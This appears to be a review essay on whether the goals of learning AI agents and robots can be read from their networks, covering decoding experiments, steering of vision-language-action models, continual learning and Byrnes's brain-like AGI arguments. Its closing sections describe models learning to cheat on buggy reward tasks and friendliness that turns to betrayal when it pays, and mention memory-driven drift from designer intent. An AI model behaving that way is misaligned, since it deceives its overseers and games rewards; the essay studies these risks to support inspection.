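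*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* looked for goals in the weights of neural networks. Weights seem the natural place to look for a network's lasting goal, if it has one, because its activity changes with every board. The paper trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Both linear and more flexible classifiers failed. The paper's explanation is that many different settings of the weights carry out the same task, so a goal doesn't produce a unique pattern in them. This was a harsh test, since raw weights are hard to read and someone could presumably have told the two groups apart by running the networks. The result does suggest looking for what stays constant in a network's plans across many situations, rather than for a fixed place where the goal is stored.

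### A simulated fly with nothing to do

The researchers knew the Sokoban player's task, but Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained agents that had none. Each agent controlled a simulated fruit fly with jointed legs, compound eyes and a sense of smell and of its own posture. Ten times a second, the network chose one of seven ready-made movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. The researchers trained 20 of these flies, each with a different intrinsic motivation as its only reward. The experiment combines a simulated body with self-generated motives, but the flies didn't build up their movements in stages and had no explicit preferred outcome.

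For the test, the researchers copied an experiment on real flies. They fixed each simulated fly in place on a ball that its steps could turn, and switched off vision and smell. In nine real flies under similar conditions, an earlier team had found brain activity that weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues ran each trained network for nine sessions of 30 minutes. They trained a linear decoder to predict the direction of every turn from the network's average activity 8 to 15 seconds before it.

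They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of left turns and right turns that the decoder gets right. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they ran the same decoder on the fly's raw posture signals and, separately, on only its average forward and turning speeds.

| Fly | Left turns | Right turns | From network or brain activity | From raw posture signals | From speeds alone |
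|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN (skill discovery) | 894 | 785 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.747 |
| NGU (novelty) | 76 | 121 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.663 |
| γ-progress (learning progress) | 10,320 | 295 | 0.603 | 0.508 | 0.724 |
| CSF (skill discovery) | 1,830 | 280 | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.590 |
| APT (varied experience) | 252 | 534 | 0.516 | 0.505 | 0.534 |
| MAX (disagreement between predictors) | 4 | 18,486 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.922 |
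| Untrained network built like DIAYN's | 195 | 189 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.523 |
| Nine real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 0.665 | – | 0.605 |

The clear winner, DIAYN, is short for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each training episode, the program draws one of 50 skill numbers, *z*, and feeds it to the network. A second network tries to guess the number from what the fly senses, *φ*, and assigns it a probability *q*. The fly's reward is

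$$r = \ln q(z \mid \phi) + \ln 50$$

The reward is 0 if the guesser does no better than chance, 3.2 if it gives the right number a probability of 0.5, and 3.9 if it gives it a probability of 1. Each skill number therefore comes to stand for a recognisably different behaviour, though nobody chooses which behaviour goes with which number.

The network's activity gave a score of 0.821, well above what the researchers got from real flies' brains, but it added little to what an outsider could have measured. Raw posture signals gave 0.791, only three points less, and two speeds gave 0.747. For NGU, the posture signals scored higher than the network. In Sokoban, by contrast, the raw board was a poor substitute for the network.

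It is also doubtful that the decoder had found plans for particular turns. The researchers held one skill number fixed for each 30-minute session, and the nine skills differed greatly in how far they favoured left or right. Anyone who recognises a skill that makes ten right turns for every left one can predict 91 per cent of its turns. The decoder learned from turns in all nine sessions together, so it could have scored well by identifying the skill and predicting its usual direction. The CSF flies also kept one skill per session, but their skills differed less in how far they favoured one side, and the decoder did little better than guessing, which is consistent with this explanation. Kutscher and colleagues interpret the skills as persistent strategies and compare them to the left- or right-handedness of individual flies. Decoding turns within a single session would show whether the decoder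 could find anything more specific than the skill.

A skill of this kind lasts, but it is closer to a habit than to a goal, because there is no outcome that the fly would try to reach by other means. It also comes from outside, like an instruction, as a number fed into the network, so an inspector doesn't need to decode it. The inspector still has to find out what skill 17 does, and the simplest way is to watch the fly.

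### Does chance-level decoding hide an intention?

The decoder produced no useful result for most of the other flies. Nine of the 20 had no score because three never turned and six turned only one way. Another six scored exactly 0.500, whichever part of the network the researchers used.

It would be a mistake to see hidden intentions in these scores. The MAX fly turned right 18,486 times and left four times. An observer who always answered "right" would be wrong in about one case in 4,600, yet would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, from getting all the right turns and none of the left. The other five flies that scored exactly 0.500 were lopsided too, if less extremely. In these cases the score means only that the decoder couldn't pick out the exceptions, and the fly's behaviour may still be very easy to predict. (The 0.922 that the speeds gave for MAX depends on four left turns, so it means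 very little.)

The APT fly is a better test because it made plenty of turns in both directions, and the decoder still scored 0.516. The most likely explanation is that the fly hadn't settled on a direction yet. The same kind of decoder scored 0.964 during the turn itself, so it could detect a direction when the network encoded one. Before a turn, the score for the untrained network, which had learned no intentions, was about the same as for APT. The researchers also picked each movement at random according to the network's probabilities, so some turns may have had no cause eight seconds earlier. But a linear decoder can't rule out information stored in a nonlinear form, and Arghal and colleagues' linear probe missed much of a map that a more flexible one recovered.

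Kutscher and colleagues also trained each fly only once, so another run might rank the motivations differently. And they didn't edit the networks' activity, so it's unclear whether the activity they decoded influenced the turns. Both limits apply to DIAYN's success as much as to the failures.

### Robots that inherit words

Vision-language-action models combine a robot body with a pretrained network, but they do not develop in stages and have no explicit preference component. In many of them, the pretrained part processes the camera images and the instruction, while a smaller network, the action expert, generates the movements.

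Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a vision and language model keeps any of its original language after it is trained to produce only robot movements. Each neuron they examined adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's running total, and comparing this list with the network's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely. In the original model, for example, one neuron made "mouse", "keyboard" and related words more likely. The team sampled ten neurons from each layer before and after robot training and looked for a common theme among each neuron's top 30 words. They found themes about as often after the training as before.

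They then chose groups of neurons by the words associated with them and fixed their activity at a set level. In simulation, "fast" neurons made the arm move 28 per cent further on average than "slow" ones. On a real arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while the "high" neurons and randomly chosen ones made little difference. In a similar task with a toy seal, the "slow" neurons led the network to propose the shortest movements, and the "fast" neurons led to movements like those of the unedited network. The arm carried out only the unedited movements in this comparison, so the slowdown was not tested physically. Putting the word into the prompt had less effect than changing the neurons.

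This is a causal link between an English word and a movement, and the researchers found it without training a probe. But "slow" and "low" describe how a robot carries a penguin, not what it is trying to achieve. Häon and colleagues add that one group of neurons can cover both "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

### An instruction that the arm may not follow

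In a robot that takes typed instructions, the instruction ought to be the easiest goal to find. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five vision-language-action models in more than 420,000 trials. They varied the prompt, for example by leaving it empty, negating it or naming another object. Probes of the models' late layers could tell these categories of prompt apart with over 99 per cent accuracy, but the models' behaviour often did not reflect the difference. When the researchers told one model, π0.5, not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

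Success rates with a correct prompt and an empty prompt show that the prompt mattered less when the scene already made the task clear.

| Model | Task obvious from the scene: correct prompt | Same, empty prompt | Several tasks possible: correct prompt | Same, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
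| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

The pattern did not hold for the fifth model, SmolVLA, which never succeeded with an empty prompt in the tasks that were obvious from the scene. *LangForce* (2026) found an even starker case of reliance on vision. A model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials on 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the sight of the table was usually enough to identify the task. An inspector who decoded the instruction from the second model would have learned what someone had asked for, but not necessarily why the arm moved as it did.

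Instructions can also send a robot to the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, a November 2026 study, the parts of the network that generate movement could get the instruction directly or through image information that the instruction had already influenced. The researchers asked the robot for a can of alphabet soup that was no longer where it had stood in training. In 29 of 50 trials, the robot first closed its hand at the old place, and it reached the soup in 21. When the researchers stopped the movement parts from reading the instruction directly, the hand went to the old place in only 9 trials and reached the soup in 41. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* concludes that the words had become a shortcut to a location.

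This case closely resembles the robot that piled toys by the door. A probe for "alphabet soup" would have given the right answer in every trial, but the observer would still have mispredicted more than half of them. The cut, a causal test, also showed that the network had the information it needed to find the soup and that the shortcut was overriding it.

Grant and colleagues recorded the activity of the action expert during one task and copied it into the network, moment by moment, while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. With π0.5, the robot followed the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 trials. The rate was 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent for GR00T. On a real arm running π0.5, the arm followed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its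 position in the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there.

They conclude that the models store motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. This seems right about the activity they copied, but we can infer less from it about the model as a whole. In π0.5, they replaced the activity in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, just before the movement comes out, which is close to replaying the movement itself. In the physical trials, they also reused the random noise from which the model had generated the original movement. Without the copied activity, the same robot went to the object in its new position. The late layers therefore hold something like a plan for the arm, and the choice of object happens earlier.

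Another of their experiments supports this. They left the prompt empty and edited the activity of the vision and language part at the positions where the instruction would normally be. This restored the choice of task in four of the five models, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. So researchers can find the current instruction in these networks and replace it. However, the edit has the same effect as typing a new prompt, and an instruction that someone can overwrite this way is not a lasting goal.

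### Which words matter, and what steering can fix

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied which parts of an instruction a robot uses. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments from simulated tasks by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, reversing directions such as left and right, naming objects that weren't there, or deleting the instruction entirely. They then measured how strongly each change affected the movements that the models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 predicted, and which layers carried the effect.

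Reversed directions and missing instructions had large effects, while synonyms had small ones, as they should. Worryingly, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect in GR00T as using a synonym for the object that was. If a robot's movements hardly change when its owner asks for an object that isn't there, the object's name is a poor guide to what the robot will pick up.

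This test used recordings, though, and compared every prediction with the original demonstration. It shows that a word influenced the movement, but not that the robot would have done the right thing. Wulff and Cangelosi also relied largely on a fast approximation to estimate the effect of restoring the original activity. When they checked it against the exact method, the correlation was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5, so their layer-by-layer results for π0.5 deserve much less confidence.

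Steering a robot's network can improve the robot's behaviour even when nobody knows what the network's activity means. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected successful and failed attempts at each of 15 simulated tasks with altered backgrounds or layouts. They trained a linear classifier to tell from π0.5's activity whether an attempt was going wrong, then used the classifier's weights as the direction for steering. Average success rose from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for steering in a random direction. In one task, where the soup and butter had swapped places, the robot often took the butter instead of the soup, but with steering it usually took the soup.

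The researchers chose which direction to push by trial, and in six of the 15 tasks they pushed towards the activity that the classifier associated with failing. Performance still improved on five of those tasks, including one where the robot had to put milk in a basket, on which it rose from 19.3 to 72.7 per cent. Lei and colleagues warn that a direction that predicts an outcome does not necessarily cause it.

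The corrections were also narrow. The direction that stopped the robot from taking butter instead of soup lowered its success rate in a scene where it tended to take salad dressing, from 59.3 per cent without steering to 46 per cent. The direction seems to correct one particular mistake, since one that represented a goal like "get the soup" should have helped in both scenes.

### Do inherited words give observers a handle?

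Words attached to neurons do give an inspector somewhere to start. Häon and colleagues could search the words for thousands of neurons without deciding beforehand what to look for, whereas Bush and colleagues could find only what they had chosen to test for, the next step onto a square and the next push off it. Someone who suspected a robot of an unusual interest in handbags could check whether any neurons favour words about bags, and what happens when their activity goes up. A network trained from scratch on touch and camera images has no such words to search.

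However, the index may be wrong because it reflects what the words meant in text. The soup experiment shows how robot training can attach a word to a place on the table instead of an object. To discover this, an inspector would need the same behavioural tests as for a network without words, but might be less inclined to run them because the label looks so clear.

A network also doesn't need language to hold information about goals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers trained a six-layer network to predict the behaviour of agents that visited places in a grid in a set order. They didn't give it the agents' destinations, but a linear probe could still read the agents' current subgoals from its activity. The probe's accuracy rose from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent halfway through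 the network. These subgoals belonged to the agents, so they are no evidence that the network had any of its own.

The most precise edits were made to the Sokoban network, which had no language training. Comparing it with a household robot is unfair, though, because the network saw the whole board and stored information about each square in a known place, whereas the robot sees through a moving camera. None of these experiments trained the same robot with and without pretraining, which would help show whether pretraining affects how precisely a network can be edited. Grant and colleagues included one robot controller without language, called ACT, but copying activity into it had no effect, so that test doesn't answer the question either.

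The Sokoban study's labeling method may be its most useful part for research on developmental robots. The researchers recorded what the agent did next and trained the probes to predict it, which requires neither language nor a person to label the data. The same method could reveal where a robot that has no language is about to go or which object it will pick up. To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to decode many such plans, across different rooms and instructions, and look for an outcome that recurs when nobody has asked for it.

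## Does learning over a lifetime help or hinder inspection?

An inspector can look for a robot's lasting goal by comparing its plans across many rooms and instructions, but the robot has to stay roughly the same in the meantime. A developmental learner keeps changing as it learns, which could make its goals easier to read, because people can watch them form, or harder, because last week's reading may no longer apply. The evidence here is about learning in stages, and most of it comes from game-playing agents and language models that have neither a body nor explicit preferences.

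### Tracing a preference back to its cause

A robot that acquires skills one after another can do very little at first, so people can test it thoroughly before it becomes complicated. If they also record what it experiences, they may be able to trace an odd tendency to its origin. For example, if a tidying robot always picks up red toys first, the record might show that it practised on red blocks for its first month.

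*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the best evidence that such a record is useful. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Many agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Afterwards, they offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted its choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

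Brown and Young predict these preferences from the training history alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the goal object's value to a target *V*. If all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

$$w' = w + \frac{V - \phi\cdot w}{\phi\cdot\phi}\,\phi$$

*w* lists the feature values and *φ* marks the features that the goal object has. Training divides any missing value equally among those features. For example, the target might be 4 and the agent might start with no preferences.

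| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a red ring | After training on a red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 2 because it is red, so "ring" gains only 1. The agent trained in both stages therefore prefers a black cross to a black ring, by 2 to 1, while the agent trained only on the ring prefers the black ring. Someone who knew only the most recent training would mispredict the two-stage agent's choice.

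The real agents behaved much like this. Early preferences persisted, and an old preference for a shared feature held back new ones. The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others (shape usually mattered more than colour). It uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training successfully predicted the preferences of those with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so most of the useful information came from what the agents had trained on rather than the order they did it in.

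This is encouraging, but the histories were only one or two entries long, and the researchers knew which features to list. A curious robot might set itself thousands of goals, and someone would have to work out whether it had learned about red things, round things or things near the sofa.

### Watching attention change

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) examined the learning process by following five agents through a million steps of CoinRun, a platform game. Three of the agents received a curiosity bonus, although the paper's introduction describes only two as curiosity-driven. At five points in training, Pandev drew heat maps of the parts of the screen that most influenced each agent's output.

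The clearest contrast was between ICM, which earns a bonus when its predictions fail, and DQN, which has no such bonus. ICM's heat maps gradually concentrated on platform edges and objects to collect, while DQN's stayed scattered. Over the whole study, ICM's attention covered 37.6 per cent of the image and DQN's 28.1 per cent. But ICM and DQN also use different learning algorithms, and coverage was only slightly higher for RND, another curious agent, than for PPO, which isn't curious (33.0 against 31.5 per cent), so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from curiosity.

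A heat map also can't identify a goal. In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to go right would both watch the platform edges. The study's evidence about internal representations is weaker still. Pandev trained a separate network on the images each agent had collected and examined that network, so the results reflect what the agents saw rather than how their own networks represented it. The study shows that, in one game, people can follow how an agent's attention develops, but it doesn't test whether they could have predicted the agent's behavior elsewhere.

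### Language models develop in stages too

Developers of language models can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training and compare them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, calls the study of this training process developmental interpretability, and notes that the field mainly aims to explain how models learn rather than to forecast or control what they do.

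In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a tool that finds a shared list of features across several checkpoints, which let them see features appear, persist or vanish. They studied grammar in three small models. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on matching verbs to subjects rose from chance to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. A feature that detected "man" mattered after 1 billion tokens, hardly at all after 4 billion, and again after 286 billion. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off at around 33 billion tokens, but the network's activity kept changing until 3 trillion, so an inspector who stopped looking once the test scores settled would have missed the later changes.

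Abilities also don't all reach the same stage at the same time. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), reinforcement learning from a single checkpoint of OLMo-2 brought the model to 97.5 per cent on a lookup task but only 8.5 per cent on arithmetic problems.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly asked language models 550 questions on topics such as immigration while training them to follow instructions. A small Llama 3 model trained on real chatbot conversations became much more neutral on immigration, with most of the shift in the first tenth of this training. The same model trained on a different set of examples became more supportive. Later training on which answers people prefer usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances. These results link experience to tendency, as a robot's record is supposed to do, although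 a stance in an answer is not necessarily a goal.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that a model's training history can matter even when the end result looks similar. They compared models that all ended up favouring Republican answers to survey questions. In one comparison, steering flipped 16 per cent of answers from models that had been neutral after their first stage of training, but only 6 per cent from models that had leaned Republican from the start. Some of this gap may reflect how strongly each model leaned at the end. Still, an inspector who saw only the final answers would have missed a difference in how easily steering could change them.

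Developers can observe a language model at successive stages of training, just as they can observe a robot as it develops. They can also go back to a checkpoint, change one thing and train again, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents. People can copy a robot's software too, but they can't rerun the week it spent in someone's kitchen. The robot's advantage, if it has one, is that its record is shorter and begins when it knows almost nothing.

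### Early tests may describe a different agent

Testing a system while it is simple relies on the later system being a more skilful version of the earlier one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate how the agent would behave in every one, which is a more thorough test than most systems will allow.

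In the run described most fully, the cheese was often in the top left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. The agent first moved up or left at random. It then abruptly began heading for the corner, taking the cheese only if it lay on a shortest route there. Later, just as abruptly, it began going straight to the cheese wherever it was. A perfect inspection during the middle phase would have correctly found that the agent wanted the corner, but that finding would soon have been out of date.

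Elliott and colleagues explain these jumps with a trade-off between performance and simplicity. For an idealised learner that has seen *n* episodes, each strategy has a score, and the learner mostly settles on the strategy with the lowest one:

$$F(n) \approx nG + \lambda \ln n$$

*G* is regret, the reward the strategy misses in an average episode, and *λ* measures its complexity. The researchers estimated average complexities of 28, 126 and 329 for the three phases. Suppose the first strategy has a regret of 0.3 and the second 0.2 (we made up the regrets). The strategy with the lower score wins. After 1,000 episodes, the first strategy wins with 493 to the second's 1,070. After 10,000, the second wins with 3,161 to the first's 3,258. The switch comes at about 8,900 episodes, without any change in the reward or the surroundings, and a certificate issued at 8,000 episodes would contain no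 sign of it.

Ordinary training only resembles this idealised learner, and the researchers say the exact relationship is still unknown. Some of their agents skipped the middle phase. But the experiment confirms the sudden changes, so testing has to continue through every stage. In the last phase, the complexity estimate drifted down while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The network was finding a different way to do the same thing, and that alone could disrupt a probe.

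### Byrnes's four objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that would match human abilities using learning methods similar to the brain's. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024), he assumes it would keep learning as it runs but doesn't think it would need a literal body, so his argument is about lifelong learning.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes accepts that people might be able to understand any given entry in such a system's world model if they had enough time. He has four objections to relying on this:

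1. Some of what the system learns may resist description, like the thousands of unspoken tricks of a charismatic salesperson.
2. Even if people can understand one entry through careful study, there may be millions.
3. The system keeps changing, so they would have to keep pausing it to examine it again.
4. A less careful company could let its system run without pauses and pull ahead.

The salesperson example is a weaker objection when applied to goals than to skills. A colleague may be unable to describe how the salesperson wins people over but still predict that the salesperson will push the most expensive car, which is all a legible goal requires. The second objection still applies, because inspectors would have to find the goal among the tricks. But they would only have to read the entries that bear on their concerns, and AI systems could help with the search. The AI investigator in *AuditBench*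 shows that this can work, though it failed in about four in ten runs even with its best tool.

On the third objection, there is some direct evidence that inspection tools go out of date. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a long list of features that people can try to label, with only a few active at a time. They trained two small language models for five rounds, each time on text that the previous version had written, and trained comparison models on fresh text from other sources. The original autoencoder fitted the self-trained models progressively worse than the comparison models.

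Updating the autoencoder mostly restored its ability to reproduce the network's activity. In the smaller model, though, information that had been concentrated in a few features stayed spread over many, so the features were less useful to a person trying to read them. Results for the larger model were mixed. These models were trained on their own text, which is unusual, whereas a robot gets its data from the world. The comparison also measures only the extra damage from training on that text, not the effect of continued learning in general. Even so, the result is a warning for robots too, because a repaired tool can pass its standard test and still be worse for inspection.

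Byrnes gives no figures for the competitive pressure, but two companies that let their systems learn in use have reported large gains. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) says that Lyft's system for matching drivers to passengers brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year, and that Cursor Tab, which suggests code, raised the share of its suggestions that programmers accepted by 28 per cent. Gains like these are a reason a company might not want to stop the learning, though the figures don't measure how much it would lose by pausing for inspection. A rule that binds every company would weaken the pressure, since no company could then gain by skipping the checks.

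### Does it matter which system is easier to read?

People sometimes tell Byrnes that the world model of a brain-like AI would be easier to understand than a language model's. He calls this a red herring, because all four problems would remain even if language models were worse. He is right to reject the idea that we needn't worry about safety because interpretability is tractable, since a system can be ten times easier to understand than a language model and still be much too hard to understand. He doesn't oppose interpretability as one part of a plan.

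For someone choosing which system to build, the amount of work each check takes could determine whether inspection keeps up, for example if a system has a million entries that need checking every week.

| Time per entry | Time for a million entries |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes of a person's work | 83 working years |
| 1 minute of a person's work | 8 working years |
| 1 second of automated checking | 11.6 days |
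| 0.1 seconds of automated checking | 28 hours |

If people do the checking, a tenfold advantage in legibility makes no practical difference, because both systems will have changed long before anyone finishes. With a fast and reliable automated checker, the same advantage determines whether the check finishes or falls further behind each week. A system could also save work by making it obvious which entries have changed. An explicit preference table does this well, because a program can compare two versions of it instantly. Relative legibility is therefore irrelevant only while both systems would take far more work to check than anyone can do.

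### Certified on Monday, different by Friday

Suppose engineers certify the tidying robot on Monday. It earns reward for every toy that leaves the floor, and it puts toys in the box wherever the box is. By Friday, it has taught itself to pull handles, so it can open cupboards, the oven and the bedroom door.

| Monday's finding | What the finding relied on | What to do on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The reward counts toys that leave the floor | A file that the robot cannot edit | Compare the two files |
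| The gripper cannot squeeze hard enough to hurt anyone | A mechanical limit | Confirm that nobody has altered it |
| Toys go in the box | The box being the only container it could use | Test again with cupboards and an oven in reach |
| The robot stays out of the bedroom | Its inability to open the door | Test again from the beginning |
| A probe predicts which toy it will pick up next | The network's activity on Monday | Measure the probe's accuracy again |
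| The robot stops when told | Tests during the skills it had on Monday | Test again, including while it is pulling a handle |

Putting toys in the oven wouldn't mean that the robot's goal had changed. It may have wanted an empty floor all along, and on Monday the box was the only way to get one. The bedroom finding was never about its goals. An inspector who records each result and why it held will know which results a new skill undermines. The new skill also creates combinations. Going from ten skills to eleven, for example, raises the number of possible three-skill sequences from 1,000 to 1,331.

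Experience with language models suggests that testing only situations that involve handles would miss a lot. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) declared which kinds of question an update was meant to affect, then gave models narrow extra training, for example on medical questions. Only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions were of the declared kind. After one medical update, accuracy on other subjects rose by a seemingly harmless 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9 per cent of the answers on those subjects had changed. Adding training to preserve the model's old decisions on other questions greatly reduced these side effects.

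*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases and a fresh set. For the robot, the fixed set would repeat Monday's rooms to show what had changed, while the fresh set would include open cupboards. The number of trials need not be huge. If the robot makes the same choice as on Monday in all of 59 randomly chosen situations, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of its choices in such situations have changed. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, they would need the same choice in all of 299 situations.

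However, even a robot that has learned nothing may not produce a perfect run. In open-ended chat, Usama and Qadir found that grouping the requests differently changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of an unchanged model's responses. Engineers would first have to measure how often Monday's robot behaves differently when it repeats the same task. Either number of trials could also easily miss a rare but serious change, such as using the oven once in 200 tidying sessions.

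### Do language models still stand still?

Byrnes's third objection used to apply to only one of the two routes, since a company could examine a finished language model and then leave it unchanged. Behdin and colleagues write that most providers still release new models only every few months. Cursor Tab, however, gets a new version every hour and a half to two hours. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, says that aligning a deployed model is no longer a one-off step, because policies, users and known failures keep changing.

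A model that keeps notes from earlier conversations or tasks can also change its behaviour without any change to its network. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents with long-term memory can gradually drift from what their designers intended, with nothing unusual at any single step. It cites simulations in which agents had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as a rough order of magnitude. If the memory is in plain text, an inspector can at least read and delete entries, but it is harder to predict how the model will act on a thousand of them together.

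Robots don't have to learn all the time, and many designers freeze them after training. But a frozen robot has trouble when floors get slippery or joints wear out, and researchers are working on that. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a robot world model that adjusts during planning if, say, an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

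In 2026, the main distinction is therefore between systems that people freeze and systems that keep learning, and each route has both. The routes still differ in how many networks need inspecting. Millions of users can share a single language model, so one inspection of the network covers them all, even if each user's agent has its own memory. Tidying robots that learn separately in 10,000 homes end up with 10,000 different networks. The manufacturer could instead pool their experience to train one shared update, then test it and send it to every home. That would make inspection practical again, but each robot would have to wait for the next update before it could use what it had learned in its own home.

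## Does it matter whether goals come from human text or from a reward signal?

Inspectors need some idea of what to look for in a network. With a language model, they can start by guessing that its goals are those a person would have in the same situation, since it learned from human writing. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that this guess mostly works for today's language models because of how they learn, but would fail badly for the brain-like AGI he expects to replace them. His argument is about developmental learning and doesn't depend on the AI having a body.

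### From watching people to wanting things

When an AI carries out a skilful plan, something other than chance must explain how it found the right actions. For a current language model, Byrnes says, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a person would output the same thing in similar circumstances. For a brain-like system, 99 per cent of it would be that the action is part of a plan that past and present rewards have made the system want to carry out.

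The difference comes from pretraining. When the next letter in a text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. In humans, hearing a friend speak changes what you expect to hear, but speaking requires commands to your own mouth, and there is no simple way to convert those expectations into commands. People do copy each other, but only when something makes them want to. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

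Byrnes then imagines seeing a man called Ahmed wait in a queue and get ice cream a few minutes later. You learn that queuing here leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, which gives you a reason to join only if you already want ice cream. Most people would also react to Ahmed himself, perhaps with pity because he looks sad, and Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives. Someone without those drives could learn just as much about Ahmed and not care about him at all.

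A brain-like learner would be in that position by default. It might understand people very well, as a hunter understands deer, and still treat them as one more mechanism to use or work around. It would be kind when kindness served its own goals. Byrnes warns that an agent with a selfish reason to cooperate in 95 per cent of situations won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5 per cent.

Some cooperation might persist out of habit, since learned preferences can outlast the training that produced them, as they did in Brown and Young's maze agents. But a system that keeps learning would keep discovering when cooperation reduces its reward, and that would weaken the habit.

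For example, two tidying robots might each learn from an owner who always steps around the sleeping dog. One robot learns to copy what people do, so it tends to step around the dog too. The other gets reward only for putting toys in the box. It learns that the owner avoids the dog, but it steps around the dog only if waking it would slow the tidying.

Having a body doesn't determine which kind of robot this is. Many robot controllers learn from recordings of people steering the robot, which include the robot's own motor commands. Such a controller can turn observations into behaviour much as a language model does.

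### What later training does to inherited motives

Language models don't remain pure imitators. Byrnes sorts a model's behaviour after pretraining into three kinds: friendly behaviour that stays friendly when circumstances change, friendly behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent behaviour. He expects the first kind to far outweigh the second, because friendliness in internet text seldom hides a callous scheme.

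Developers then train the model towards answers that people prefer, often with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{pre}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *π*<sub>pre</sub>(*y*) is the probability of behaviour *y* after pretraining, *r* is its score and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Training on the score multiplies the probabilities of equally scored behaviours by the same factor. Lasting friendliness and temporary friendliness look identical to the people scoring them, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

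Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks rewards success instead. Byrnes expects this to favour ruthlessness, partly because some early tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. We made up the numbers in the table to illustrate his argument. In the table, preference training multiplies both friendly kinds by 50, and training for success then multiplies the second kind by 4.

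| Stage | Stays friendly | Turns when it pays | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 60% | 3% | 37% |
| After preference training | 94.1% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| After training for success | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1.0% |

The ratio of the first kind to the second is 20 to 1 until the last stage, when it falls to 5 to 1. Byrnes thinks better-designed tasks could reduce the damage, but doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

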